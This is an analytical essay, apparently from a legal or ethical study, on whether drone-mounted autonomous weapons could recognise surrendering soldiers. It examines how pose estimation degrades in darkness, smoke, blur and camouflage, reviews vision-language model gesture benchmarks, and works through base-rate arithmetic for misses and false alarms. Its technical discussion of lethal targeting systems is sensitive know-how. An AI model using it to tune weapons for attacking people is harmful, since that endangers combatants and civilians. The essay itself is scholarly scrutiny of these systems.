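The posture rule with N = 15 needs half a second of video, so the drone with the cheap camera would hit the man before the rule could detect his raised hands. Even instant detection would probably come too late, because a drone that can accelerate sideways at 2 g needs about 0.55 seconds to move three metres off course.

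The better camera leaves enough time if the software places the joints reliably. If the software places all four joints correctly in only 80% of frames, the rule takes more than 4.5 seconds on average, as calculated earlier, but the drone has only 3.6 seconds.

Trained classifiers also take time. *RSC-GestureNet* (Li, Gao and Fu, 2026) describes one that reads the arm signals of Chinese traffic police with 93.3% accuracy. It reported a new command correctly after an average of 0.15 seconds, but each decision used the last 32 frames, just over two seconds of video. A drone at 100 kilometres an hour covers 59 metres in that time, so most of the frames would show the man from much too far away.

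These figures apply to a drone that flies straight into its target. A drone that hovers and drops grenades may watch the same man for minutes, and its software could wait for a better view.

### The view from above

A drone overhead has a clear line of sight to many people whom a camera on the ground can't see, but it has a poor angle on raised arms. Let *δ* be the angle at which the camera looks down, from 0 degrees at the horizon to 90 degrees straight down. Let *φ* be the angle by which an arm leans from the vertical towards the camera. In the picture, the wrist of an arm of length *L* then appears above the shoulder by

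$$L\cos(\delta + \varphi)$$

This ignores perspective, which matters little unless the drone is very close. At 60 degrees, an arm held straight up appears half its true length. At 80 degrees, it appears about a sixth as long, and from directly overhead only the hand is visible, beside the head.

A slight lean of the arms makes the problem worse. If a man faces the drone and his raised arms lean 30 degrees towards it, a camera looking down at 60 degrees shows his wrists level with his shoulders, so the posture rule doesn't detect a surrender. The rule can also detect a surrender where there is none. If a soldier has his back to the drone and holds both hands out in front of him, as he would to aim a rifle, his wrists appear well above his shoulders in the picture.

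A drone's camera angle is known, so engineers could correct the rule for it. They would need the arms' positions in three dimensions, which software has to infer from a flat image. This inference is least reliable when the arms point at the lens.

The person detector may also cut off the arms before pose estimation begins. Farooq and colleagues trained a detector on a mixture of aerial and ground-level pictures. In views from above, the box it drew around a person frequently left out an extended arm or included a background object that looked like one. The pose estimator works only on what is inside the box. If the arm is outside, the software still produces a position for the wrist, but the wrong one.

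### Darkness

In dim light, few photons reach each pixel. Random variation in their number, together with noise from the camera's electronics, can be as large as the difference in brightness between an arm and the background. Brightening the picture amplifies the variation and noise along with that difference.

Measuring how darkness affects pose estimation requires knowing where the joints are in pictures too dark to show them. Lee, Rim and colleagues (2023), in *Human Pose Estimation in Extremely Low-Light Conditions*, solved this with two cameras behind one lens. One took a normal picture while the other took the same picture through a filter that blocked 99% of the light. The researchers marked the joints on the bright picture and copied them to the dark one. Their dataset, ExLPose, contains 2,556 such pairs, taken at several exposure times to vary the darkness.

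Pictures darkened by a filter may differ from pictures taken at night, so Lee and colleagues also photographed people at night with two other cameras. *Domain-Adaptive 2D Human Pose Estimation via Dual Teachers in Extremely Low-Light Conditions* (2024) calls these 360 photographs a more objective test because the darkness is real and the photographs aren't used for training.

Chen, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *UDAPose*, tested a pose estimator on both sets. They first trained it only on well-lit pictures, then trained a modified version on artificial night pictures. An image generator made the night pictures from well-lit ones by imitating the darkness and noise of real dark photographs, which did not need joint markings. The table gives the AP.

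| Test pictures | Trained on well-lit pictures only | Adapted, from about 2,000 well-lit pictures | Adapted, from about 12,000 well-lit pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-lit | 60.1 | 67.3 | 71.7 |
| Filtered, normal difficulty | 3.4 | 38.7 | 47.9 |
| Filtered, hard | 0.4 | 28.0 | 37.2 |
| Filtered, extreme | 0.2 | 11.7 | 19.4 |
| Real night, first camera | 11.3 | 55.0 | 70.5 |
| Real night, second camera | 13.4 | 47.9 | 69.7 |
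| Dark scenes from another collection | 0.3 | 31.0 | 45.7 |

Software trained only on daylight images is almost useless in the dark. With enough adaptation, the same kind of software does nearly as well on real night photographs as on well-lit ones. This adaptation requires unlabelled night photographs, which an army could collect quite easily.

In a chapter on deep-learning target recognition, written before these results, the lawyer Joshua Hughes argued that adapting software to new environments works only with simple data and is unsuitable for armed conflict. Chen and colleagues' results count against the claim that it works only with simple data. The last row of the table gives some support to the claim that it is unsuitable for armed conflict, because the adapted model did much worse on dark scenes from a collection it had not been adapted to.

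The night photographs were also far better than most drone video. Lee and colleagues give their resolution as 6,000 by 4,000 pixels, and one of the two cameras was a full-size model with a large sensor. A small drone camera collects less light and, when shooting video, has to split it among many frames.

Chen and colleagues also changed how the network handles joints that are barely visible. Pose estimators learn both how to find joints in an image and what bodies usually look like. The modified network relies more on what bodies usually look like when it can't find the joints, and it could still produce a whole, plausible skeleton in almost complete darkness. This raised the average score, but it may be a disadvantage for recognising surrender. Raised hands are unusual, so a network that infers the position of an invisible arm from its training data will probably place it where arms normally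 are. A rule that detects surrender from posture would then receive a high-confidence skeleton with its hands down.

An alternative is to brighten the picture before analysing it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the best of four brightening programs brought the average AP on the filtered pictures to only 8.9, compared with 27.0 for the smaller adapted model. *Robust Low-Light Human Pose Estimation through Illumination-Texture Modulation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) got much better results from brightening. It retrained the brightening programs on ExLPose, and one came within two points of the paper's own method. These scores are not comparable with those in the table, because ExLPose provides dark pictures with marked joints for training. Even with that advantage, the paper's method scored 41.7 on the filtered pictures, only a little over half of its 76.8 on the well-lit ones.

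### Body heat

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm objects emit, so it needs no light. Farooq and colleagues' detector scored 7.1 on thermal pictures from drones when trained only on ordinary drone pictures, and 52.5 after they added other collections, some of them thermal, to its training data. Its score on ordinary pictures of city streets barely changed. A thermal camera and the right training therefore make it much easier to find people at night.

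Reading their posture is harder. Farooq and colleagues inspected a sample of thermal pictures and found the poses less reliable than in colour pictures. The software more often confused a person's left and right joints when it was unclear which way he was facing. That error would not affect the posture rule, which gives the same result if left and right are swapped.

Resolution may be a greater obstacle, because thermal cameras usually have fewer pixels than ordinary ones. With 640 pixels across a 60-degree view, a person appears 30 pixels tall at 33 metres, a distance the fast drone covers in 1.2 seconds.

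Thermal images also lack some of the evidence of surrender. They do not show colour, so a white cloth looks like any other cloth at the same temperature. A rifle on the ground soon reaches the temperature of the ground and disappears from the image, so the software cannot see that the man has put it down. Gloves and thick sleeves hold heat in, which makes the hands and arms fainter. On a hot day, the ground may be as warm as skin, so even bare hands may not stand out against it.

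### Blur, compression and lost signals

Darkness causes blur because cameras compensate with longer exposures. Suppose the first camera turns at 30 degrees a second while its drone banks. The picture smears by about one pixel in a 1/1000-second exposure in bright sun, but by about 17 pixels in a 1/50-second exposure at dusk, nearly twice the length of a raised arm at 100 metres. The arm's own movement hardly matters at that distance, since a hand rising at three metres a second smears by only one pixel in the longer exposure.

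A stabilised camera mount, like the one on Farooq and colleagues' drone, removes much of the rotation, but the cheapest attack drones may not have one.

*PoseBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much blur and other image damage reduce the accuracy of pose estimators. It tested 60 versions of 15 estimators on a standard collection of photographs, damaged in ten ways at five levels of severity. The table gives the average AP for two versions of ViTPose. Farooq and colleagues trained the small version further on drone pictures before flying it.

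| Pictures | Small ViTPose | Largest ViTPose |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Blur and noise | 49.6 | 58.9 |
| Compression and colour loss | 60.4 | 68.6 |
| Too dark, too bright or changed in contrast | 59.0 | 67.0 |
| Patches missing over joints | 60.4 | 66.9 |

Blur and noise reduced performance the most, and the largest network withstood them best. Larger pictures did not make the networks more robust. With them, one older network scored slightly higher on undamaged pictures but slightly lower on damaged ones.

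The figures are two years old and come from networks trained only on undamaged pictures, so current software may do better. However, the photographs were mostly taken from the ground at moderate distances. Compression that blurs a few pixels of a large arm may erase a distant person's forearm that is only two pixels thick.

The type of software also matters. Some pose estimators, including OpenPose, find all the joints in a picture before sorting them into people. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the score of one program of this type fell from 67.7 to 43.2 under compression and colour loss, much further than the score of either version of ViTPose.

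Compression affects software on a ground station most, because the video reaches it over a radio link with limited capacity. Compressed video mostly stores the changes from one frame to the next, so when interference destroys part of a frame, the error can persist until the next complete frame arrives. If the damaged part contains the man's arms, they may be unreadable for a second or more. A drone that analyses its video on board avoids this problem, but its computer can run only smaller networks.

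Ma and colleagues simulated lost data by covering joints with blank patches. Programs that calculate joint positions directly coped better with this than programs that use heatmaps. The researchers suggest that the direct method makes better use of the rest of the picture. Here too, the software is estimating the position of a joint that isn't visible. A hidden wrist is much harder to place from the rest of the picture than a hidden knee, which can be placed fairly well from the hip and foot.

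None of these scores covers wrists and shoulders alone. AP averages over 14 or 17 joints, most of which the posture rule ignores, so it could overstate or understate accuracy on the joints that matter. Farooq and colleagues found that the nose, eyes and ears were the hardest joints to locate from above, so wrists may do better than the average suggests. But Li and colleagues single out wrists and elbows as the joints that distance, blur and obstruction can corrupt, even though their pose estimator found a body in 99.6% of frames. Detecting a body is therefore weak evidence that its arms were located correctly.

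### Smoke, leaves and trenches

Smoke reduces contrast, and the loss compounds with depth. If two metres of smoke let through half the light from a man's arm, ten metres let through about 3%. The smoke also scatters daylight into the lens, which covers what little remains with a grey haze.

Ma and colleagues did not test smoke, but changed contrast, the closest to smoke of their ten kinds of image damage, was among the most harmful. *When Human Pose Estimation Meets Robustness* (2021), an earlier benchmark, included weather among its 15 kinds of damage, but according to Ma and colleagues it covered only four networks, all of an older type. Good evidence is therefore lacking on how pose estimators perform in battlefield smoke.

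Thermal cameras can see through some smoke and dust that blocks visible light, because infrared radiation has a longer wavelength. Armies also make smoke that blocks infrared.

Solid objects hide the arms completely. The usual test for this is OCHuman, a collection of 5,081 pictures of people who largely hide one another. The small ViTPose scored 58.8 and the largest 67.9, each more than ten points below its score on ordinary photographs. The pictures are more like a group of soldiers surrendering close together than a man behind a tree. Farooq and colleagues' software also had difficulty when one box contained several people close together.

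When a drone looks across a trench, a steeper downward angle shows more of a man's body but makes his raised arms look shorter. Suppose he stands in the middle of a trench 1.8 metres deep and one metre wide. At about 35 degrees, the drone can see him down to his shoulders, and his arms appear at four-fifths of their length. To see him down to the waist, which may help a detector find him at all, the drone must look down at about 60 degrees, and his arms then appear at half their length. A camera at ground level sees only his forearms above the edge, and a detector trained on whole people may not recognise them as a person. A drone looking along a straight stretch of trench avoids the problem.

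Leaves and branches hide part of an arm. They may also look like arms, and unfamiliar background clutter often caused Farooq and colleagues' detector to report people who were not there. Moving objects are easier to separate from a cluttered background, and the researchers observe that detecting small figures sometimes requires information about movement. A man who surrenders and stands still, as his captors would want, gives the detector no movement to use.

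### Camouflage and winter clothing

Camouflage works on software as it does on people, by making the body harder to distinguish from the background. Farooq and colleagues report that their pose estimator still fails on strongly camouflaged people, and that dark clothing can make it hard to tell a person's feet from his shadow. They give no separate score for either case.

*COD10K-C* (2026) suggests how camouflage and bad conditions combine. It tested four programs on pictures of camouflaged objects, mostly animals, with eight kinds of image damage, each at five levels of severity. Blur and noise reduced performance most. A small program trained on damaged pictures kept 92.3% of its score on undamaged ones, so suitable training helps considerably.

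Ma and colleagues tested pose estimators on people and animals. When the lighting changed, a medium-sized ViTPose kept 82% of its score on people and 77% of its score on animals, while an older network kept 76% and 64%. The researchers think the scores fell further on animals because animals' colours resemble their surroundings. For a soldier in camouflage at dusk, the drop may be closer to that for animals than to that for people.

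Hughes notes that camouflage is a lawful ruse and not perfidy, because it misleads the enemy without inviting his trust. A soldier does not have to take off his camouflage before he surrenders, so it still hides his raised arms when he most needs the enemy to see them. In snow, he may be wearing a white suit and white gloves. Thick sleeves and equipment also change the outline of his shoulders and may prevent him from raising his arms fully. Pose estimators could learn these shapes if someone filmed examples of them.

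### Why more frames help less than expected

A camera takes dozens of frames a second, so software that misses raised arms in many of them could still detect them soon enough if the frames were independent. For example, if it detected raised hands in 60% of frames and one detection in ten frames were enough, the chance of missing all ten would be 0.4 to the power of 10, or about 0.01%.

Frames a thirtieth of a second apart are far from independent because they show the same man from nearly the same place, in the same light and behind the same branch. The average of 60% can arise in different ways, and the table shows the share of people missed in three invented cases.

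| How the 60% comes about | Missed after 10 frames | Missed after 100 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame has an independent 60% chance | 0.01% | Practically none |
| Half of the people are easy to read (95% a frame) and half are hard (25%) | 2.8% | Practically none |
| Cover hides the arms of one person in five throughout, and the rest have a 75% chance a frame | 20% | 20% |

In the third case, even an hour of watching would not reduce the software's misses below 20%. If the test results included only the 60%, readers could not tell this case from the first.

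The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) also distinguishes reliability, how often a system fails, from predictability, how it will perform in a particular circumstance. A detector that misses 5% of surrendering people on average might miss almost none on a clear afternoon and almost all of them in a wood at dusk. A commander sending it into the wood at dusk would need to know its miss rate in those conditions.

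Accepting a single detection also makes false alarms more likely, because one bad frame in a hundred is enough to cause one. Requiring several detections to agree can delay the correct result, as Li and colleagues found with a system that reported a command only after a set number of successive predictions matched. Raising that number reduced flickering between commands but also lowered the overall score, so they set it at one.

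More frames help when something changes between them. Drifting smoke may clear for half a second and show both arms. If a drone circles a man from 50 metres away at 10 metres a second, its camera films him from the front and the side within eight seconds, and a tree that hid his arms at first may no longer block the view. If the drone dives at him instead, he grows larger in the picture, but whatever blocked the view at the start of the dive is usually still in the way at the end.

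### What other sensors add

A second sensor helps for the same reason as a second viewpoint, as long as it fails in different circumstances. Adding a thermal camera to a colour camera helps in darkness and thin smoke, but not when a wall hides the person's arms. Suppose each camera misses 20% of surrendering people. If their misses were independent, the two together would miss only 4%. If a wall hid the arms from both in 15% of cases, and their other misses were independent, together they would miss just over 15%.

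Radar works in darkness and smoke, and measures distance and speed accurately. It could show that a man who had been standing still is now running. Zhang and colleagues cite work that recovers a person's skeletal pose from short-wavelength radar, though doing so from a moving drone at 100 metres would be much harder. Radar can also detect metal but, like the weapon Sparrow imagined, it cannot distinguish a rifle in a man's hands from one at his feet.

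Event cameras record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole pictures, which suits them to darkness and fast movement. Chen and colleagues describe them as an alternative for night-time pose estimation, but note that they need special hardware and that combining their output with ordinary video is complex. Event cameras would be less useful for observing a man who has stopped moving, because a still scene produces few changes in brightness.

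Of these sensors, only a microphone could pick up a shouted surrender from behind a wall. The shout would have to be audible over the battle and the drone's own rotors, and the system would then have to identify which of several men had shouted. A microphone could more easily detect nearby gunfire, which would show that someone is still fighting, but not whether it is the man with his hands up.

Software also has to determine which sensor is reliable. Li and colleagues' system scores the reliability of each joint and gives less weight to joints with low scores. When the arms as a whole are hard to see, it shifts weight from the part of the network that combines posture with colour to the parts that use posture and movement alone. If the result is still uncertain, the system can give no answer, which is a different output from finding that the officer is giving no command. A surrender detector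 needs the same distinction, because the posture rule, as written, gives the same output for a man whose hands are down and a man whose hands it cannot detect.

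## From a gesture to an intention

Even a perfect detector of raised hands would detect only a posture. The posture, the signal and the intention to surrender don't always occur together. A soldier climbing a ladder may have his hands raised without signalling anything. One who shouts from a cellar that he gives up has signalled surrender, but a camera can't see his posture. One who has decided to surrender but is crouching in his dugout until the shelling stops hasn't yet signalled his intention, so the enemy may still attack him. A soldier can also signal surrender without meaning it.

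### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow argues that a machine has to get as far as the intention. His concern is the ethics of autonomous weapons, and he leaves their legality to others. His argument has four steps:

1. The actions that indicate surrender differ between countries and between types of military unit, and the two sides in a war may understand the conventions differently.
2. Recognising surrender is therefore fundamentally a matter of recognising an intention.
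3. A person who surrenders has three intentions: to stop fighting and place himself under the enemy's control, to signal this so that the enemy perceives it, and to make any failure to perceive it negligent or unreasonable.
4. Evolution has made people very good at working out what others intend, and it will be extremely hard for a machine to come close.

Sparrow wrote in 2015 that if people can recognise surrender, a sophisticated enough machine could too, but he expected the task to remain difficult for machines for perhaps several decades.

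The least obvious part of Sparrow's argument is the intention to make a signal that others can't reasonably ignore. It draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin's work on how people act by speaking. Someone who says "I promise" makes a promise by saying so, rather than reporting one. Sparrow argues that a soldier who raises his hands and means it likewise surrenders by making the gesture, rather than reporting a surrender that has already taken place in his head. From that moment it is wrong to attack him. Because the gesture changes what others may do to him, it has to be one they can't reasonably overlook.

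This seems to credit soldiers with more thought than they have. A conscript who throws up his hands as a drone comes at him is hardly considering what would count as negligence. But the requirement could apply to the signal instead of his thoughts, so that the gesture must be one a reasonable attacker would notice and understand. This is close to "should be recognized" in Article 41, and an observer can check it without knowing what the soldier is thinking.

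### Whether the law requires mind-reading

There is a legal objection to the whole argument. Article 41 protects a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", whether or not he has that intention. A man who raises his hands but hopes to escape later therefore has the same protection as a man who surrenders sincerely, until he tries to escape. On this view, software only needs to classify an observable act, as it would classify sitting or waving.

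The attacker does not have to establish sincerity, as the objection says, but whether an expression is clear depends on its context. Raised hands clearly express surrender when a man walks out of a trench towards enemy guns, but not when he is on a ladder or celebrating with friends. The Court in *Korbely* also tied its minimum signal to the circumstances of the case. A signal is also addressed to somebody. A soldier who stretches his arms, unaware of a drone 300 metres above him, is not signalling to it. To distinguish this from surrender, the software may have to estimate what he can see and hear, and from that infer whether he knows the drone is there.

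Intentions matter even more once a surrender is under way. Jasutis and colleagues advise captors to fire only in response to a hostile act or a demonstration of hostile intent, such as a sudden movement towards a place where a weapon might be hidden. Someone who drops a hand to their belt may be reaching for a grenade or holding up their trousers. In the case of the forty surrendering men, the guide describes the difficulty as one of interpreting the runners' intent.

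A weaker version of Sparrow's conclusion therefore holds. Software has to work out what a soldier is doing, and often what he is reacting to, but it can hold fire without knowing whether he is sincere. Vision-language models are the obvious candidates for this because, unlike a posture rule, they process the whole scene.

### What vision-language models make of gestures

In *Mind the Motions*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2025) divide the reading of body language into three tasks that roughly match posture, signal and intention: detecting a movement, knowing what it usually means, and explaining what it means in a particular scene. They showed models four-second clips from films, sitcoms and reality shows, and took the possible meanings from a published dictionary of 407 body-language cues. In some clips, a noticeable movement meant nothing, and the correct answer was to say so. The table gives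 the percentage of correct answers for people and for two of the models.

| Task | Psychologists | Other people | OpenAI's o1 | Qwen 2.5 (32B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a given movement appears | 89.0 | 92.0 | 45.0 | 69.3 |
| Explain a meaningful movement | 76.3 | 63.3 | 64.9 | 65.5 |
| Recognise that a movement means nothing | 86.3 | 73.3 | 50.6 | 30.0 |

In a separate test without video, large models' answers matched the dictionary's meanings better than the psychologists' answers did. The models could therefore state what gestures are supposed to mean, and they explained meaningful gestures about as well as untrained people. They were much worse at identifying the movements, and they assigned meanings to movements that had none.

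That last tendency could cause either kind of error in a surrender detector. The detector might mistake a man scratching his head for one who is giving up, or a prisoner's twitch for a move towards a weapon. However, the test measures agreement with one body-language dictionary, and the models are old. One small model scored 95.6% at detecting whether a movement appeared, which was better than people did. But it recognised only 6.5% of the meaningless movements, so it may have tended to answer yes.

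In *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could recognise actions without the objects that usually identify them. They recorded actors miming actions such as a basketball shot and transferred the movements to animated figures. Given four options, people chose the right action 99.6% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, did so 52.3% of the time. The models were almost perfect on ordinary films of the same actions.

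The background greatly affected the models' scores but barely affected people's. Gemini's score rose to 68.6% with a fitting background, such as a basketball court for the mimed shot, and fell to 37.2% with an unfitting one. A surrendering soldier is surrounded by trenches, smoke and armed men, which all suggest fighting, so a model that relies more on the surroundings than on his arms might miss his surrender. Cho and colleagues did not test this, and newer models may rely less on the background.

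They also inspected Gemini's written descriptions of the mimes to find out where it went wrong. In 80% of the failures, it had described the movement incorrectly, while in only 15% it had misinterpreted a correct description. Together with the dictionary test, this suggests that these models had more trouble perceiving the gesture than interpreting it.

Newer models still have trouble with gestures on thermal video. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Failure Modes of Vision-Language Models for Human Activity Understanding in Thermal HRI*, tested seven models that can run locally on a single workstation graphics card. They used 865 indoor clips of 20 people performing 62 actions. The best model was right 52.3% of the time at the standard frame rate and 52.7% at twice that rate, compared with 5% for guessing among the 20 options. The models often mistook a "stop" gesture for someone lifting a hand, which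 describes the movement but misses its meaning. They also labelled some clips of people pushing or punching each other as conversation.

Giving the models time to reason did not help. One model corrected 25 answers and got 24 others wrong, while a larger one corrected 13 and got 30 others wrong.

Hu and Chen also played some events backwards or shuffled them in blocks of up to three seconds. This changed between 16% and 20% of the two tested models' answers, but did not reliably make the models worse at naming the event. Most of the events were held postures or contact with an object, for which order matters little. Order matters much more in a surrender, because a film of a man laying down his rifle shows him picking it up when played backwards.

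Hu and Chen also gave the models the option to answer that they couldn't tell, and instructed them to use it, but the models did so unreliably. When the correct action was missing from the list, one model chose this option only 6.1% of the time. Another chose it 98.5% of the time, but also declined to answer almost every question that had a correct option. In a weapon, the first model would guess when it should decline to answer, and the second would give almost no information.

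The evidence on inferring intentions is thinner. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a psychological test that uses clips of two moving triangles. In some clips, one triangle seems to coax or mock the other. For these clips, typical adults' descriptions score 4.3 out of 5 for how far they attribute intentions to the triangles, while the models' descriptions averaged 2.31. The models came close to the adults when one triangle simply chased or followed the other.

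Only four clips showed coaxing. The models saw 16 still frames from each clip instead of video, and other language models scored the answers. Surrender may also be easier to recognise than coaxing between triangles, because a person who surrenders has a body and uses a conventional signal. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested 16 models in scenarios where they had to notice and act on others' nonverbal signals. The open-source models mostly failed, but a system built around explicit reasoning about other minds succeeded, so the task is possible for machines.

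### How much surrender signals vary

Sparrow claims that surrender signals vary between countries and units, citing only a textbook on military ethics by Stephen Coleman. Signals do vary between units, because a tank crew, a ship and a pilot have different equipment to signal with. It is less certain that they vary between countries.

Buchan's survey found that the white flag means different things to different states. But Jasutis and colleagues report that a significant number of military manuals accept laying down weapons and raising the hands as a sign of surrender, and the Court in *Korbely* called the requirement to do so widely accepted. Armies also differ over when a signal takes effect. Under New Zealand's doctrine, for example, enemy soldiers may have to wait for a lull in the fighting, or for more troops to arrive, before anyone accepts their surrender.

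There is therefore little evidence that the raised-hands gesture itself varies between cultures. Soldiers probably do differ in details such as how high they hold their hands, whether they kneel, and whether they put their hands behind their heads. These differences would rarely confuse a person, but they could affect the result of a posture rule. A study comparing how soldiers from different armies surrender in practice would be useful, but none seems to be available.

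There is stronger evidence that AI models understand gestures from some countries better than those from others. For *Mind the Gesture*, Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) asked 268 people from 51 countries how offensive 25 gestures were in different places. Crossed fingers wish someone luck in the United States but can be obscene in Vietnam. The vision-language model Llama 3.2 judged 65% of the American cases correctly and 48.3% of the others. The gestures did not include raising both hands in surrender, so the study gives no direct evidence about surrender.

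*Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 5,095 questions about what people in pictures from many cultures think, feel or intend. The best score was 93.88%, but the researchers suspect that models gained points by preferring pleasant answers to unpleasant ones. On questions about people with mistaken beliefs, scores ranged from 19% to 83%. The paper also cites an earlier test in which GPT-4V's accuracy on questions about local culture varied from 43% to 72% between countries.

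### How a detector comes to miss some people more than others

A detector can miss one group far more often than another without anyone intending it. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of the surrendering people in the training data raise both arms straight up, and the other 5% hold their hands at shoulder height. Let $m_1$ be the miss rate for people with straight arms, $m_2$ the miss rate for people with hands at shoulder height, and $f$ the false-alarm rate. If misses and false alarms count equally, training tries to make this sum as small as possible:

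$$L = 0.95\,m_1 + 0.05\,m_2 + f$$

Suppose the software misses 40% of the people with hands at shoulder height. A looser version would miss 20% of them, but it would also flag soldiers carrying boxes, raising the false-alarm rate by two percentage points. Halving the misses would lower *L* by only one point, while the extra false alarms would raise it by two, so training produces the stricter version. If the two groups were the same size, halving the misses would lower *L* by ten points, the false alarms would still raise it by two, and training would produce the looser version.

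The stricter version's overall miss rate can obscure how often it would fail against a particular army. If it misses 2% of people with straight arms, its overall miss rate is 3.9%, which looks good on a data sheet. But the rate would be 40% against an army whose soldiers surrender with their hands at shoulder height.

Testing the small group separately would reveal a miss rate of 40%, but ruling out a lower rate would require testing many people. If the software recognises all 20 people in a test, its true miss rate for that group could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below about 1%, the software would have to recognise 300 people without a miss.

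The groups could differ in clothing, build or equipment as well as gesture. Cho and colleagues found that models' accuracy varied more than people's when the researchers replaced the male figure with a female one or moved the camera. For a surrender detector, the most worrying group is the enemy. An army that films staged surrenders as training data will probably use its own soldiers, in its own uniforms and with its own habits of surrender. The detector would then work better on those soldiers than on the enemy soldiers it is more likely to be used against.

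### People who do not raise their hands, and civilians who do

The law protects a soldier whose wounds leave him defenceless, even if he gives no signal. A soldier with one shattered arm who can still fight has to signal surrender, but he cannot give the usual sign of two raised hands. Article 41 can still protect him because it covers anyone who should be recognised in the circumstances as hors de combat, and a person who sees one hand up and the other arm hanging limp will probably understand that he is surrendering.

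A posture rule that needs both wrists will miss him. If he has lost the arm, the pose estimator may still produce a position for the missing wrist. If that position scores high enough, the software will treat the missing hand as lowered.

A vision-language model could in principle notice the injury. But the models that Hu and Chen tested often mistook staggering for walking or turning, so on a battlefield they could take a badly hurt man for a healthy one. It is hard to find published tests of gesture software on wounded or disabled people, people who freeze, or civilians who copy the gesture, so the size of these problems is unknown.

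A soldier who freezes with his arms at his sides has not expressed an intention to surrender, so software that classifies him as not surrendering is probably right in law. But the law only permits an attack on him and does not require it. A soldier facing him might see that he was terrified and harmless and decide not to shoot, whereas a weapon using that software would hold fire only if its designers had provided for such cases.

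Freezing is more dangerous for someone who has already raised his hands. Buchan found that states treat refusal to obey a captor's reasonable orders as hostile. A man who does not kneel when told to may be paralysed with fear, deafened by a blast or unable to understand the language, but on video he looks as if he is refusing.

Civilians may raise their hands because they have seen soldiers do it, or to show that they are unarmed. They are not surrendering in Sparrow's sense, because they were never fighting and so cannot intend to stop. If a detector reports that they are surrendering, it is wrong, but the mistake does no harm at first because the weapon should not attack civilians anyway.

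Software that records a civilian with raised hands as a surrendered soldier may cause him harm later. If he lowers his hands and walks away, as he is entitled to do, the software may classify this as an attempt to escape, which would end a soldier's protection. The software therefore has to allow for the possibility that he was never a combatant.

### Groups in which only some people surrender

The shots at Goose Green may have come from Argentines who had not seen the white flag. But Jasutis and colleagues call the incident disputed, and the men who raised the flag may themselves have fired. The guide treats these two cases as quite different.

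Whatever the reason for the shots, the weapon may attack whoever fired them, and the men with the flag keep whatever protection the flag gave them unless they were the ones shooting. The software therefore has to locate the source of the fire, which is difficult if the two groups are a few metres apart in the same trench. At that distance, any weapon with a large blast could hit both. According to Jasutis and colleagues, an attack on lawful targets may incidentally injure people who have surrendered, provided the harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage.

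It would also be useful to predict whether the other group will stop shooting, which depends partly on whether they can see the flag. A drone overhead may film both the flag and men who cannot see it. Zhang and colleagues tested their nine models on a similar problem. They showed each model several blocks on a table, with a screen hiding one of them from a "director" on the far side. When the director asked for the largest block, the model had to choose the largest one he could see.

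Seven of the nine models failed in all 12 scenes, usually because they chose the block hidden from the director. Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeded in all 12. Three of the seven succeeded in at least 10 scenes when the prompt made them first work out what the director could see. A drone's software might likewise do better if it first had to work out where the flag was visible from.

Twenty of the forty men start running fifty metres from the captors' trench. They might have several reasons, and each would leave different evidence.

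| Why they might be running | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Their own side is shooting at them | Shots or explosions behind them |
| Nobody told them to walk, or they did not understand | A record of the instructions and the language used |
| Someone on the captors' side has fired and they have panicked | Shots from the direction of the trench |
| They are attacking | Weapons or grenades in their hands |

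Soldiers who are surrendering may run because they panic. In the guide's account of the Malmedy massacre of December 1944, a German officer began shooting at American soldiers who were surrendering. They panicked and ran, and the Germans shot them as they fled. Software that detected only the running would have classified it as an attempt to escape.

Much of this evidence would be outside a drone camera's view, and there would be little time to collect more. At five metres a second, the runners would reach the trench in ten seconds.

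The runners' behaviour is also relevant to the separate decision about the twenty men who are still walking. The software will treat the walkers as attackers if it gives that behaviour too much weight, but it will miss a useful warning if it ignores the runners.

Models also keep track of individuals less accurately as groups grow. In *FineBench*, Faure, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models four-choice questions about particular people in films. The best open model they tested on the full set, a version of Qwen 2.5, was right 71.7% of the time when there were two people in the picture and 53.4% when there were ten or more. When separate software marked the person in question, the model's overall accuracy rose by only half a percentage point.

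Even a much better system would probably get someone wrong in a group of forty. If it classified each man correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all forty right only 13% of the time. At 99%, it would get them all right about two times in three. In practice, the errors would tend to occur together, because whatever led the software to misjudge one running man would probably apply to the other nineteen.

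## What misses and false alarms do to a decision to fire

A figure such as "95% accurate" counts misses and false alarms equally, although their consequences are very different. The expected number of each depends on how many of the people the weapon encounters are surrendering.

Suppose a weapon encounters 1,000 enemy soldiers, one at a time. 20 are surrendering and 980 are fighting, and its detector classifies 95% of each group correctly. These figures are invented, as are any others in this section that don't come from a named study.

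| | Surrendering | Fighting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector reports surrender | 19 | 49 | 68 |
| Detector reports no surrender | 1 | 931 | 932 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 alerts, or 28%, are genuine, because the base rate, the share of people who are in fact surrendering, is low. Fighters outnumber surrendering soldiers 49 to 1, so the 5% of fighters wrongly flagged outnumber the 95% of surrendering soldiers correctly flagged.

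A useless detector can even score higher on accuracy than a useful one. Software that never reported a surrender would be 98% accurate because it would classify all 980 fighters correctly, but it would miss all 20 people who were surrendering.

### The same reading in a different battle

Let *b* be the base rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The chance that a person is surrendering although the detector has reported no surrender is

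$$P(\text{surrendering} \mid \text{no alert}) = \frac{b\,m}{b\,m + (1-b)(1-f)}$$

The table applies this, and the matching formula for alerts, to the same detector at four base rates.

| People surrendering per 1,000 | Share of alerts that are genuine | Chance that a person without an alert is surrendering |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 28% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 83% | 1.3% |
| 500 | 95% | 5% |

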